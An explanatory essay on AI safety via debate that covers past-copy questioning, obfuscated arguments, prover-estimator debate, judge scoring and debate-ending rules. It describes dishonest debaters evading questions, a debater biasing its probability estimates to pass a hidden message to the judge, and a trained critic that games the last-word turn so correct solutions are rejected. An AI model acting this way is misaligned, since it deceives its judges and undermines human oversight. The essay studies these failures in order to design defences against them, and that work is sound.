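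The instructions for a debate that stops early are less reliable. If the debaters have conceded every objection, the judge should assume that each one would probably have succeeded. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that this is wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection with a better than 10% chance of success, and the honest debater should challenge it only if that gives a better chance of winning than conceding. A concession may therefore depend more on each side's chances of winning at that point than on the merit of the objection.

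The team first planned to compare judges' accuracy with two baselines: their guesses before reading anything, and their guesses after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. It later settled on a fixed target of more than 90% correct verdicts within ten minutes. This high target was quicker to test, and it matched the researchers' goal of a clear, systematic advantage for honesty that both experimenters and participants could feel.

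The character limits fit the ten-minute budget. One round contains at most 1,000 characters of arguments and objections, or about 170 words, so a judge could read five rounds in roughly four minutes. Barnes and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the new rules and say only that questioning an earlier copy of the opponent seemed to help in several practical examples.

### A copy that doesn't know what came next

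Instead of making an argument, a debater may question the opponent's past self.

1. The questioner picks something the opponent has written, which may be a claim, an objection or an answer to an earlier question, and writes a question of at most 200 characters about it.
2. The system makes a copy of the opponent as it was immediately after writing that text.
3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
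4. The questioner may repeat this a moderate number of times, for example ten, with a fresh copy each time, and may choose which answer to show the judge.

Barnes explained to Filan that the principle defines a statement's meaning as whatever its author would have said it meant if asked right after writing it. The idea came through Paul Christiano from Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism for a complexity class.

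In an example from Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater claims there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The dispute narrows to the numbers up to 10, where it claims there are five primes instead of four. It gets five by claiming three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10", which counts the number 5 twice. Before objecting, the honest debater asks a past copy of its opponent to define "between 5 and 10" using inequality signs. The copy says it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the honest debater objects that the claim of two primes is false. If the copy had included 5, the two ranges would have overlapped, and the honest debater could have objected that the two counts don't add up to the total.

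The timing matters because the questioner needs the answer before deciding where to attack. The dishonest debater's present self would know which half was under attack and could choose the other definition, but the earlier copy has to choose without knowing which half will be attacked.

A protocol that uses language models can create a copy of a debater by restoring the transcript up to the chosen point. It should probably restore the debater's private notes as well, because without them an honest copy may have no record of what the debater meant.

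### Consistent, inconsistent or silent

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater could ask an earlier copy of the opponent whether "the iceberg's displacement" meant the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only the volume of ice. Barnes and colleagues consider three outcomes.

*If the copies answer consistently*, either answer exposes a flaw in one of the two steps of the dishonest debater's argument. If they say "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the conclusion, because the bath overflows only if total displacement increases, and the dishonest debater has shown only that more ice is underwater. If they say "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking.

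If the copies contradict one another, the honest debater quotes an answer that conflicts with what the opponent is saying now. A dishonest debater might answer at random to avoid committing to a position, but the honest debater can expose this by asking the same question several times.

If the copies refuse to answer or reject both options, the honest debater can rephrase the question to address their complaint. If they still refuse, the debater can quote the refusal as evidence of evasion.

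Barnes and colleagues worried most about the third outcome, in which a very evasive debater says nothing specific enough to expose a false step or be contradicted. They hoped this would be limited because a debater must make specific claims to win. If a past copy says that claim C "is framed in the wrong way" and is neither true nor false, the debater shouldn't be able to rely on C later, because its opponent can quote the copy's answer. But they thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the mechanism.

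Questioning a past copy of the opponent depends on the judge giving the quotation enough weight, and judges often fail to notice a dodge. The method therefore works better with a fixed penalty. If two differently worded questions to past copies get no permitted reply, the protocol can treat the claim as withdrawn. This is also fairer than penalising a live debater, because the past copy couldn't have known whether an answer would hurt it.

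A stranger difficulty arises when both debaters are the same model. A dishonest debater needs its copies to give answers that agree with one another but that its opponent cannot predict. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players. Teammates lose unless they make the same move, but they cannot secretly agree on one. Any reasoning that lets a player predict a teammate also lets the other team predict them both. The researchers thought that this game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that both sides would want to keep, and that training on it might produce strange or unstable behaviour.

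### Ten answers and one quotation

Asking a question several times makes it much easier to catch a debater who answers at random. If a dishonest debater's copies contradict its current position 30% of the time, asking once has a 30% chance of catching it, and asking ten times has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10).

Honest debaters also slip, by misreading a question or wording an answer badly. If an honest debater's copies do this 5% of the time, asking a question ten times will produce at least one slip about 40% of the time. The dishonest debater can then quote a slip and leave out the good answers.

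An answer is weaker evidence when the questioner can ask repeatedly and choose which answer to quote. The dishonest debater is six times as likely as the honest one to contradict itself when asked once, but only about 2.4 times as likely to do so at least once when asked ten times. A judge who sees a contradiction without knowing how many times the questioner asked will give it far too much weight.

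The protocol can fix most of this by counting contradictions instead of relying on one.

| Rule for catching a contradiction | Copies contradict 30% of the time | Copies slip 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One asking | 30% | 5% |
| At least one in ten askings | 97% | 40% |
| At least two in ten | 85% | 9% |
| At least three in ten | 62% | 1% |
| At least three in twenty | 96% | 8% |

Asking a question twenty times, with a threshold of three contradictions, catches nearly as many dishonest debaters as the 2020 rule and wrongly catches about a fifth as many honest ones. The extra repetitions use more computation but none of the judge's time. A dishonest debater can escape detection by lowering its contradiction rate to 5%, but its copies then almost always give the same answer, so the honest debater knows which step to attack.

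These rates assume that the questioner asks about only one thing. A debater who asked five different questions ten times each would find at least one slip by the honest debater 92% of the time. Requiring three contradictory answers to the same question reduces this to about 6%. Questioners would also look for the claim that the honest debater worded worst, where the slip rate may be far above 5%. The number of different questions therefore needs a limit, just as the number of live questions does.

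Counting answers works best when the copies choose between fixed options, because a program can then do it. For free-text answers, someone has to decide whether two answers conflict. A reader of the 2020 account gave the example of one copy saying "dog" and another "canine", which is a contradiction only if the difference affects the argument. The opponent should also be allowed to add one answer from the same batch next to the quoted one.

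*Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* describes a comparable rule in American courts, where a judge may keep relevant evidence from a jury if dangers such as confusing or misleading them substantially outweigh its value as proof. The essay suggests that a mediator could similarly screen debaters' arguments before the judge sees them. A mediator who reads all ten answers could block a quotation that misrepresents them, although a simple count would prevent much of the same misrepresentation and leave less room for the mediator's own mistakes.

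An honest debater's slip rate also depends on how much it has worked out in advance. A protocol in the UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight* (2025) has this problem on a larger scale. It assumes that human judges are wrong on a small share of questions and lets one debater, Bob, overrule that share of their answers. A complete list of the answers to overrule would be far too long to write, so the protocol takes a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. It asks Cliff about each answer separately and resets him every time, so Bob can't overrule answers just because they are inconvenient. It also uses sample questions to check that Cliff doesn't overrule too often. The main reservation in the post is that Cliff must have worked out a great deal beforehand, which could be very hard.

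The same reservation applies to ordinary questioning. An honest debater that has not considered whether its word "iceberg" includes the air will give mixed answers. A copy should be allowed to reply "I hadn't settled that," as long as the debater then chooses a meaning and keeps it for the rest of the debate.

### What the judge doesn't have to read

A clarifying question in the open debate uses up turns, and the opponent may dodge it. Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent takes place outside the main debate. Ten answers of 200 characters total 2,000 characters, twice the length of a full round, but the judge reads only the question and one answer, 400 characters in total. The honest debater can also ask questions that lead nowhere without the judge seeing them.

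If debaters can settle meanings outside the rounds, the round limit only has to leave enough rounds to narrow the dispute. Under the 2020 rules, however, a quotation takes the place of the questioner's argument in that round, so a debater who wants to quote three answers on three different points still needs three rounds.

Private questioning also lets the debaters use what they know about each other, especially if they are the same model and can predict what the other would say. One reader of the 2020 account doubted that copies know everything about each other, since each might put all its effort into its own side. The reply was that the two debaters could share a network's internal activity as well as its weights, so in effect the same network would be consulted twice. Two different models would lack this access and would have to ask each other what they meant.

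### From PSPACE to NEXP

An ordinary debate can't settle questions beyond PSPACE, because a computer with enough memory for one transcript can work out who wins with perfect play by trying every possible continuation, erasing each one before it starts the next. Barnes and colleagues argue that questioning a past copy of the opponent lets debate reach NEXP, the class of questions where a yes answer has a proof that may be exponentially long and can be checked in exponential time.

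In one example, a network has 2^100 points, and a short rule determines which of them are joined by lines. Alice claims that every point can be coloured red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Her proof would be a complete colouring, which is far too long to write down.

In an ordinary debate, Bob can ask his opponent for the colours of particular points, and she can invent each one to fit those she has already given. If no valid colouring exists, she must eventually get stuck. But Bob may have to ask about so many points that the debate ends first.

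With past copies, Bob can question her as she was just after she made her claim.

1. Bob picks two points joined by a line and asks separate copies for their colours. Each copy sees only one of the points.
2. If the copies always give the same colour for the same point, their answers define a complete colouring. When no valid colouring exists, some line in it must join two points of the same colour. Bob, who has unlimited computing power in the theory, knows which line that is. He quotes the two answers, and the judge only has to compare two colours.
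3. If the copies answer at random, Bob considers the colour they give most often for each point, which comes up at least a third of the time. These colours also form a complete colouring with at least one bad line. When Bob asks about the two ends of that line, he gets the matching colours at least one time in nine. After 50 attempts, he has at least a 99.7% chance of a pair to quote.
4. If Alice is honest, all her copies use the same valid colouring, such as the first in alphabetical order. Whatever Bob asks, he will never get a matching pair.

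A debate with past copies can settle every question in NEXP, because each one can be turned into a puzzle of this kind. The argument resembles an older result about interactive proofs, in which a verifier who questions two provers separately can also settle every question in NEXP. In the debate, the second prover is an earlier copy of the first that lacks some of the first's memory.

Barnes and colleagues instead consider a long computation whose states are too large to write out. The dishonest debater describes these states, and the honest debater asks earlier copies of its opponent for single bits of them. If the copies answer from one definite state, the debaters can narrow the dispute to one wrong step, as in the prime-counting debate. If the dishonest debater then changes its description of that step to avoid losing, repeated questions about the same bit will almost certainly expose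 the change.

The colouring proof needs selective quotation because step 3 relies on Bob discarding every failed attempt. This is harmless in theory because an honest Alice never makes a mistake. If her copies gave a wrong colour even occasionally, Bob could keep asking until he got a matching pair, and she would lose a debate she should win. A protocol for real models therefore can't use the proof's quotation rule unchanged.

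The proof also depends on debaters with unlimited computing power, who can find the one bad line among exponentially many. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), kept past-copy questioning as their solution to ambiguity but concluded that the hope based on this result had been too optimistic. They argue that when debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computing, people can trust only conclusions in MA, a much smaller class of questions whose proofs are short enough for a debater to write out and a judge to check using random choices. Their main reason was obfuscated arguments, which past copies don't solve, because a copy that doesn't know where the flaw is can't reveal it. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) likewise notes that debate reaches a smaller class if the debaters don't play optimally.

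The protocol with Cliff borrows the idea of past copies, but prover-estimator debate, a 2025 design that aims to prevent obfuscated arguments, uses neither past copies nor counterarguments. UK AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* treats as an open problem whether a protocol can bring back counterarguments and questioning of past copies while keeping that design's advantages. It also lists debate with past copies among several protocols that all fall short in some way.

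### Versions for people

Nobody can copy a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues proposed two substitutes for their experiments.

In the first, debaters can agree to return to an earlier round. If Bob's answer about an earlier statement surprises Alice, the debate goes back to the round when he made it. Bob confirms what he meant, and both sides replay the debate from there. Once a debate runs to the end without going back, each side has correctly predicted every answer it cared about, which has the same effect as holding both to their answers from the start. In principle the process could take exponentially long, and a debater who is about to lose could keep going back to prevent a verdict. The rule depends on good faith, which the researchers accepted because they were using people only to test incentives meant for machines.

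The second substitute uses teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside, and both debaters may write notes on what they mean, which the judge doesn't see. If Alice suspects that Bob has adapted an answer to suit the situation, she can issue a challenge:

1. Bob's partner reads the debate and notes up to the statement in question, and answers the same question.
2. Alice's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, without knowing who gave which.
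3. Alice's partner guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins the debate.

Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version, and readers quickly found problems. A blind guess is right half the time, so even if a wrong guess loses the debate, a team that expects to win less than half the time should issue a challenge whether or not it suspects anything. A dishonest team with a 10% chance of winning would raise it to 50% by challenging. The challenge also passes information to Alice's partner, who gets to read the whole debate. If the rules allow only one challenge per debate, a dishonest team may use it early so that the honest team can't.

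A reader suggested yes-or-no questions instead, with Alice winning outright if Bob and his partner answer differently. This removes the guess, but Bob's team could agree always to say yes. Randomly reversing the wording for one of them would prevent this. Alice could still ask something so obscure that two honest people would disagree about it. Yes-or-no questions also reveal less. In a word-guessing game, a player can keep switching to a new secret word that fits all the answers so far. Asking the player's past self to name the word would expose this, but a yes-or-no question might not.

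By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had described a simpler team version, in which the partner reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and then answers the questions directly. This gives debaters a reason to write clear notes about what they mean, and leaves them no guess to gamble on. However, an honest team with hurried notes can contradict itself by accident.

In any version, a debater without a case should gain almost nothing from a challenge. With AI debaters, requiring more contradictions for a challenge to succeed can achieve this. Suppose a successful challenge wins the debate outright and an honest debater slips 5% of the time. A baseless challenge would then win 40% of the time if the rule required one contradiction in ten, and about 1% of the time if it required three in ten.

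## Telling evasion from an honest inability to answer

A debater who is right can't always answer a fair question, though a protocol that penalises non-answers assumes it can. An honest debater may know that the other side's conclusion is false without knowing which step of the argument is wrong. If the protocol treats "I don't know which step" as evasion, the objection fails and the false argument stands.

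### One false step in a hundred

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 100 steps. The conclusion follows only if every step is true, and exactly one is false. Neither debater knows which. Bob knows the conclusion is false because he found the right answer by a different method. Checking a step takes so much work that the judge can check only one per debate.

Bob has to guess which of the 100 steps is false, and he finds it about once in 100 debates. In the other 99, the judge checks a true step and Alice wins. As in the prime-counting debate, more rounds don't help a debater who has to guess. Bob can reach a single step in about seven rounds by halving the argument, but his chance of finding the false one is still 1 in 100. If each step breaks down into 100 smaller ones and the debate goes a level deeper, his chance falls to 1 in 10,000. Running more debates does help,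 but with 100 steps Bob would need about 300 debates for a 95% chance of finding the false step at least once.

Shifting the burden to Alice fails in the opposite way. Suppose all 100 steps are true, and Bob, now the dishonest debater, says that one of them must be false but he can't tell which. If that objection won the debate, nobody could defend a long argument. The judge sees almost the same thing whether or not the argument has a false step. One debater vouches for the argument, the other says it has a flaw somewhere, and the step the judge checks is true every time if all the steps are true and 99 times out of 100 if one is false.

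### Obfuscated arguments in the 2020 experiments

Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments and illustrated them with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. The debaters argue over whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater says yes, because a standard test shows that the number is not prime, and offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X.

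The honest debater knows that at least one of those two statements is false. If it could always tell which, about a thousand such answers in a row would reveal a factor, and nobody knows how to factor a number of this size. So it can only say that one of them is wrong. The dishonest debater can give the same kind of answer about the proof that the test works, saying that part of it is wrong without saying which part.

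Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to defeat a real debate. The honest debater could probably convince the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is informative. They were more worried about a general method for defending a false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these is false, and finding out which one requires determining whether A is true. A variant splits each of the two statements again, using new statements that are equally likely to be true or false, and still leaves only one false statement. After seven splits, only one of 128 statements is false.

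In an ordinary debate, the sub-claims also have to sound like something an honest debater would say. As far as the team could tell, a dishonest debater could produce such sub-claims for every physics question in its experiments. In Barnes and Christiano's examples, it is unclear at each early branch which half contains the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it without checking every claim.

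Honest arguments didn't look very different from dishonest ones. The team wrote out two honest arguments, and each already had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on the final claims, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable.

One reader suggested that the honest debater start a debate about whether the other side's argument is of this kind. The reply was that the honest debater's reasons may be hard to defend. For example, a physicist who has solved many similar problems may distrust an argument because the way it sets up the problem feels messy. That can be a good reason for the physicist to doubt the argument but useless to a judge who has never solved such a problem.

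This is evidence that people can build such arguments, but the team reported no win rates for them and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

### Writing out the whole argument

One solution is to ensure that the honest debater can always find the false step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) does this with the single-step challenge. A person must be able to check each step Alice writes out, and Bob predicts which one the judge would reject.

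In the 100-step example, Bob checks 100 steps instead of guessing. If an argument has T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly as T log T, and this is enough to win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. The method is called doubly efficient because the work is manageable for both the honest debater and the judge. By comparison, the honest debater in the 2018 proofs may have to simulate exponentially many steps.

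The method has three demanding assumptions.

- *A person could check the whole argument, given enough time.* A system that reaches the right answer through a shortcut it can't put into words gets no benefit. For a large piece of software, the programmer would have to document every part so thoroughly that the documentation already answered any plausible criticism.
- *The debaters predict human judgement accurately.* Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may credit them with too much, and leave open whether approximate predictions would do.
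- *Small shifts in human opinion don't change the result much.* If people become slightly more or less likely to say yes to each question, the chance of a given final answer may change by less than K times the largest of those shifts. The method saves work only if K is small compared with the square root of T.

The last assumption matters because people disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves one out and says that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters look at that study, and Alice wins the point if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters. With K equal to 1, the published protocol requires her figure to be within 1/600 of the raters' and collects about 20 million opinions to check it. That number is constant, as the theorem guarantees, but these constants make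 the protocol impractical.

In a debate that meets these assumptions, Bob could see and check every step, so "I don't know which step is wrong" is not a valid excuse. If he doesn't name a wrong step, the judge can reasonably treat that as agreement.

### Answering with a probability

When there are too many steps to check, Bob needs another way to say what he knows. In the 100-step example, he can't truthfully say that any particular step is false, but he can say that each has a 1% chance of being false.

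Barnes and Christiano let debaters state probabilities, and one of the two problems they ran into came from simply picking a winner. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the other says 99.99%. If the protocol favours whoever was closer, the exaggerator wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Relative to the honest debater, the exaggerator then gains 0.02 when the claim is true and loses 5.3 when it is false, so it loses on average.

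The other problem is that sub-claims can depend on one another. If Bob knows that at least one of A and B is false, but says only that each has a 50% chance of being true, the judge may conclude that there is a 25% chance that both are true. Bob has to be able to add that if A is true, B is false.

Prover-estimator debate is a game built around such answers, with Alice as the prover and Bob as the estimator. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes the game in plain language, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* contains the proofs.

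1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks one sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. That sub-claim becomes the new claim, and the debate returns to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge settles the last claim.

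In each round, the protocol works out what Bob's new probabilities imply about the claim above them and compares this with the probability he gave that claim earlier. Alice gains if the two differ in the direction she named and loses if they differ in the other. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces Bob's new probabilities. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and later rounds carry more weight.

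So Alice, rather than Bob, has to point to a mistake. In the example with one false step, Bob says the conclusion is certainly false. When Alice splits the argument into halves, he says each half has a 50% chance of being sound and that exactly one of them is. When she splits one of the halves, he gives each quarter a 75% chance. Whichever parts she picks, she ends at a single step that he calls 99% likely to be true.

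If she says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in the 99 debates out of 100 where the step is true and loses 0.99 in the one where it is false, so her average gain is zero. Her average gain is also zero if she says "too high". Bob never found the false step, and he didn't need to find it to keep her from gaining on average.

The proof shows that Bob can always do about this well with not much more computing than Alice, if each claim splits into only a few sub-claims. His work grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims. That factor is 64 when Alice splits a claim in two, and about a billion when she splits it in ten. The proof shows that good probabilities exist, but it constructs them from the true answers, which nobody has, so in practice training has to find them.

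Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. A reader asked what happens if Alice can find the flaw but Bob can't. Irving replied that the theory assumes the two models are similar, and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments Bob couldn't defend against.

### When small errors add up

Now suppose all 100 steps are true and Bob is lying. He gives the same probabilities as before, and they are just as consistent. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but off by only one percentage point on each step. When Alice says at the end that 99% is too low, she gains only 0.01 because the step is true. An honest Alice gains about 0.01 more than a dishonest one, and she would gain even less with a longer chain.

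The theory excludes this case by requiring stable arguments. Let z be the list of true answers to the sub-claims, and let M be the agreed rule for combining them into a verdict on the main claim. Let z′ be a randomly altered list in which each single answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε above zero and every way of altering the list within that limit,

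Pr[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρ × ε.

If each piece of evidence has only a small chance of being wrong, the verdict should also have only a small chance of being wrong, at most ρ times as large. In the chain of 100 true steps, Bob can make one randomly chosen step false. Each step is then wrong 1% of the time and the verdict is wrong every time, so ρ is 100. Li and colleagues measure this fragility, which was only 4 in their example with two thirds of the papers.

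(The *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* paper first defined stability with conditional probabilities, which left an error in its main theorem. The corrected version of July 2026 uses the definition above.)

If Alice is honest, her argument is stable, and she can answer the sub-claims, she earns on average at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debate narrows. A dishonest Alice earns close to nothing, even if her argument is unstable. The protocol therefore errs towards rejection, turning down correct but unstable arguments along with the false ones that look like them.

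This is also Beth Barnes's main reservation. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The difficulty in 2020 was telling good long arguments from bad ones, and a protocol can always stay safe by refusing every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes didn't think the new protocol solved the original examples. It mostly gives up on arguments in which every step must hold.

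How much this matters depends on how often a true claim has a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that one exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the claim, but they don't know how often that happens, or whether a judge could tell that the evidence is independent. Barnes thought the honest debaters in the 2020 experiments might have used poor tactics and could perhaps have relied more on separate lines of evidence. Irving agreed that the question needs experiments, and thought most later studies had been too small to detect the problem.

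Li and colleagues improved the guarantee in October 2026 without removing the restriction. In their protocol, Bob samples a sub-claim, with odds he calculates from the argument's structure, instead of giving probabilities. This makes honest play the best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. The earlier guarantee holds only on average and lets Bob's strategy depend on Alice's. But a chain of 100 steps still needs on the order of 100 debates.

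### Training language models on the game

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate. The questions were about passages of several thousand words, and each debate was over the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, a very small model. Larger commercial models judged the final sub-claims by majority vote over several checks. Training ran for up to 100 rounds. Guan and Hou updated the estimator every round to make its probabilities more accurate, and the prover every fifth round to raise its reward.

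Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far it had moved from the original model stayed almost flat. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, though the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the three-billion model, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims above them, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level even though it could see the passage.

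Guan and Hou describe the outcome as degenerate strategies, in which the models either exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settle into play that conveys nothing. Their figures support the second description better, since a prover that barely changed can't have learned to exploit much. They also argue that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale, but their list of limitations includes small models, shallow debates and noisy judging. The study had no test with hidden flaws, so it provides little evidence about obfuscation. It does show that the incentives in the proof don't automatically produce a model that can follow them.

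Two details matter for anyone who wants to permit "I don't know". An estimator that answers 50% to everything gives valid answers that provide the judge with no information, and the training did not move it far from that. In a baseline run without training, a few debates were recorded with a perfect error score of zero because the estimator had failed to produce a valid probability and the program had nothing to score. Any protocol that skips non-answers when it adds up the points makes the same mistake.

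### What else a debater can do with room for error

A protocol that accepts estimates must tolerate small errors, and a debater can exploit that tolerance. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses the version of doubly-efficient debate in which one debater, Alice, reports probabilities. She wants to win, but she also wants to convey something the debate isn't about. For example, the question may be whether a bridge is unsafe, and she also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance is to blame.

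In the mathematical model, Alice nudges every estimate slightly up if the hidden message is yes and slightly down if it is no. A small enough nudge changes her chance of winning by at most about 1.3 percentage points. When K = 1, any nudge below 1/2,400 is small enough. But information about the message accumulates roughly in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the nudge, so after enough rounds, what the judge sees of the debate reveals the message.

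A debater would need millions of rounds to convey much with a nudge that small. But a practical protocol would have to tolerate far larger errors. If a debater could bias its answers by ten percentage points without penalty, the same formula suggests it would need roughly a hundred rounds, and fewer if it could also choose its wording and evidence.

Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge the average error over a window of recent rounds as well as any single estimate. An honest debater's errors mostly cancel out in that average, but a consistent bias remains. A window of 256 rounds is enough to detect a bias of 1/2,400. In their theorem, a debater with such a bias then wins at most one debate in 150, and one without it still wins at least three in five when it is right. The check gives the judge more work and blocks only this way of passing a message, so Alice can still choose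 which true things to mention.

### Which replies to allow, and what they should cost

A judge can't tell whether an "I don't know" is honest from the reply alone. But a protocol can allow the reply in a form that puts honest debaters at little disadvantage and is of little use to dishonest ones.

| Reply | Allow it? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure my claim is true" | Yes, with a probability | The claim counts only at that probability |
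| "I know this, but I can't explain why" | Yes | The claim drops out, and the debater may spend a turn on a replacement |
| "One of these steps is false, but I don't know which", when the debater could have checked them all | No | It doesn't count as an objection |
| The same reply, when there are too many steps to check | Once per argument, with a probability for each step | The debater can't choose which step the judge looks at |
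| "I don't know", with no number | Once, and then the protocol asks for a number | If none comes, the reply counts as 50% and gets a score like any other |

Stating a probability weakens an honest debater's case, because a case that rests on five independent claims at 90% each is only 59% likely to hold. This is fair, since the judge should be less sure of such a case. A debater that can't explain a true claim also loses that claim, as it would after dodging a question twice, but it keeps the rest of its case and can look for evidence that the judge can follow.

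When Bob says he doesn't know which step is false, the protocol should draw steps at random, giving more weight to those he thinks are more likely to be false. The judge checks as many as the budget allows and scores Bob's probabilities against the results, which penalizes him for casting doubt on true steps. If he gave every step a 50% chance of being false and ten checked steps all turn out true, his squared errors add up to 2.5, compared with 0.001 if he had said 1%.

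These scores don't distinguish an honest Bob who says 1% from a dishonest one who says 1% about a sound argument. The protocol has to settle that case by the argument's structure. Catching a false argument with 95% probability takes up to about 3 × ρ^d random checks, so a judge who can make 20 checks can accept an argument with ρ up to about 7 if the debate narrows once, or about 2.6 if it narrows twice. Below that limit, Bob's objection fails unless a check turns up a false step. Above it, the objection succeeds and the argument doesn't count, whichever side made it.

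An honest Alice with a chain of 100 steps would lose that argument if the judge could check only 20. She can keep her conclusion either by supporting it with several independent lines of evidence, which lowers ρ, or by writing out the chain in steps small enough for Bob to check on his own. In the second case, Bob then has to name the false step.

The protocol should keep a running average of each debater's errors across the debate. A debater who is honestly unsure will sometimes guess too high and sometimes too low. If a debater's estimates keep missing in the direction that helps its side, it should lose the tolerance for error that the protocol gives other debaters.

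## Scoring the judge and deciding who ends the debate

A debater with a bad answer only has to withstand questioning until the debate ends. Its opponent can use the rules on repetition, dodges and past copies only while turns remain, so it matters who can end the debate and when.

| Ending | What an evasive debater does about it |
|---|---|
| A fixed limit that everyone knows | Dodges late questions and saves its best attack for the last turn |
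| The judge decides | Makes further rounds look pointless while it is ahead, and raises new issues while it is behind |
| One debater resigns | Never resigns |
| A random or unannounced end | Dodges straight away and hopes the debate stops |

### The turn nobody can answer

With a fixed limit, a debater can work out when questions stop mattering. Suppose a debate has six rounds, both debaters write at the same time, and the rules allow one free repeat after a dodge. A question asked in round 2 gets a dodge in round 3, a repeat in round 4 and an answer in round 5, which the questioner can use in round 6. A dodge defeats any question asked after round 2. If the debaters speak in turn instead, a question and its reply fit into one round, so a dodge defeats only questions asked in rounds 5 and 6.

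The other debater cannot answer what is written in the last turn. In *Research Update: RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift* (2026), one copy of a model proposed a solution to a competition maths problem, a second copy criticised it, the proposer replied, and the critic had the final word. After some training, the critic learned to agree with the solution in its first turn and denounce it in its last. The judge, a weaker model, rejected more and more correct solutions. A stronger judge did the same, but the increase was slower.

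The researchers suggest making the final statements simultaneous. Irving and colleagues proposed simultaneous moves in 2018 to remove any advantage in going first or second. They also proposed playing each debate twice with the order reversed, which doubles the judge's reading. But a critic can hold back its attack for a simultaneous last turn just as easily, and the proposer still can't reply. A rule that bans new claims and objections in the final turn, and lets debaters only quote and compare what is already in the transcript, would address this. The checker that looks for repeated claims could enforce it.

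A debate with a fixed limit may also be unsettled when time runs out. Anthropic's *Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a plan in which a debate can end undecided if neither side has made a complete and convincing case. This makes it harder for a dishonest debater to win, since confusing the judge is no longer enough, but it also makes the honest debater's job harder. The first experiments left the option out for simplicity. A dishonest debater who can't win would presumably aim for an undecided result, which is harmless if people then don't rely on the answer.

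### Why the judge shouldn't stop on feeling sure

In the holiday debate between Alaska and Bali, the traveller could feel sure too early at two points, before thinking of the passport and before learning about the expedited service. If the traveller ended the debate as soon as they felt sure, the choice between Bali and Alaska would depend on which statement had made them feel sure.

Irving and colleagues let a debate end when a debater resigns, because the debaters have a better idea than the judge of what remains to be said. If the judge decides when to stop, a debater has a reason to make it seem that nothing is left to say. For example, if Alice knew about the expedited service, she would do best to present the passport as settling the question and hope that the traveller ends the debate there.

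Irving and colleagues also propose a test for the protocol as a whole. If you ask the judge's opinion after every statement and it is still swinging back and forth at the end, the debate isn't working. You can also use these opinions to decide when a single debate may end, by not letting it stop right after a swing.

### A study in which judges chose when to stop

Michael and colleagues still let the judge decide when to end the debate. Only the debaters could read the science-fiction stories, which ran to about 28,000 characters. Without any limit, they could have quoted a whole story to the judge, but the researchers wanted to know what a judge could learn in limited time.

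Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong one, and the researchers chose questions that most people got wrong after skimming the story for 45 seconds. The judge first gave each answer a probability, almost always near 50%. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and then the judge, debater A and debater B took turns. A speech could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation that the software had checked against the story. On each turn the judge could ask questions, had to update the probabilities, and could end the debate.

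The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05 × t,

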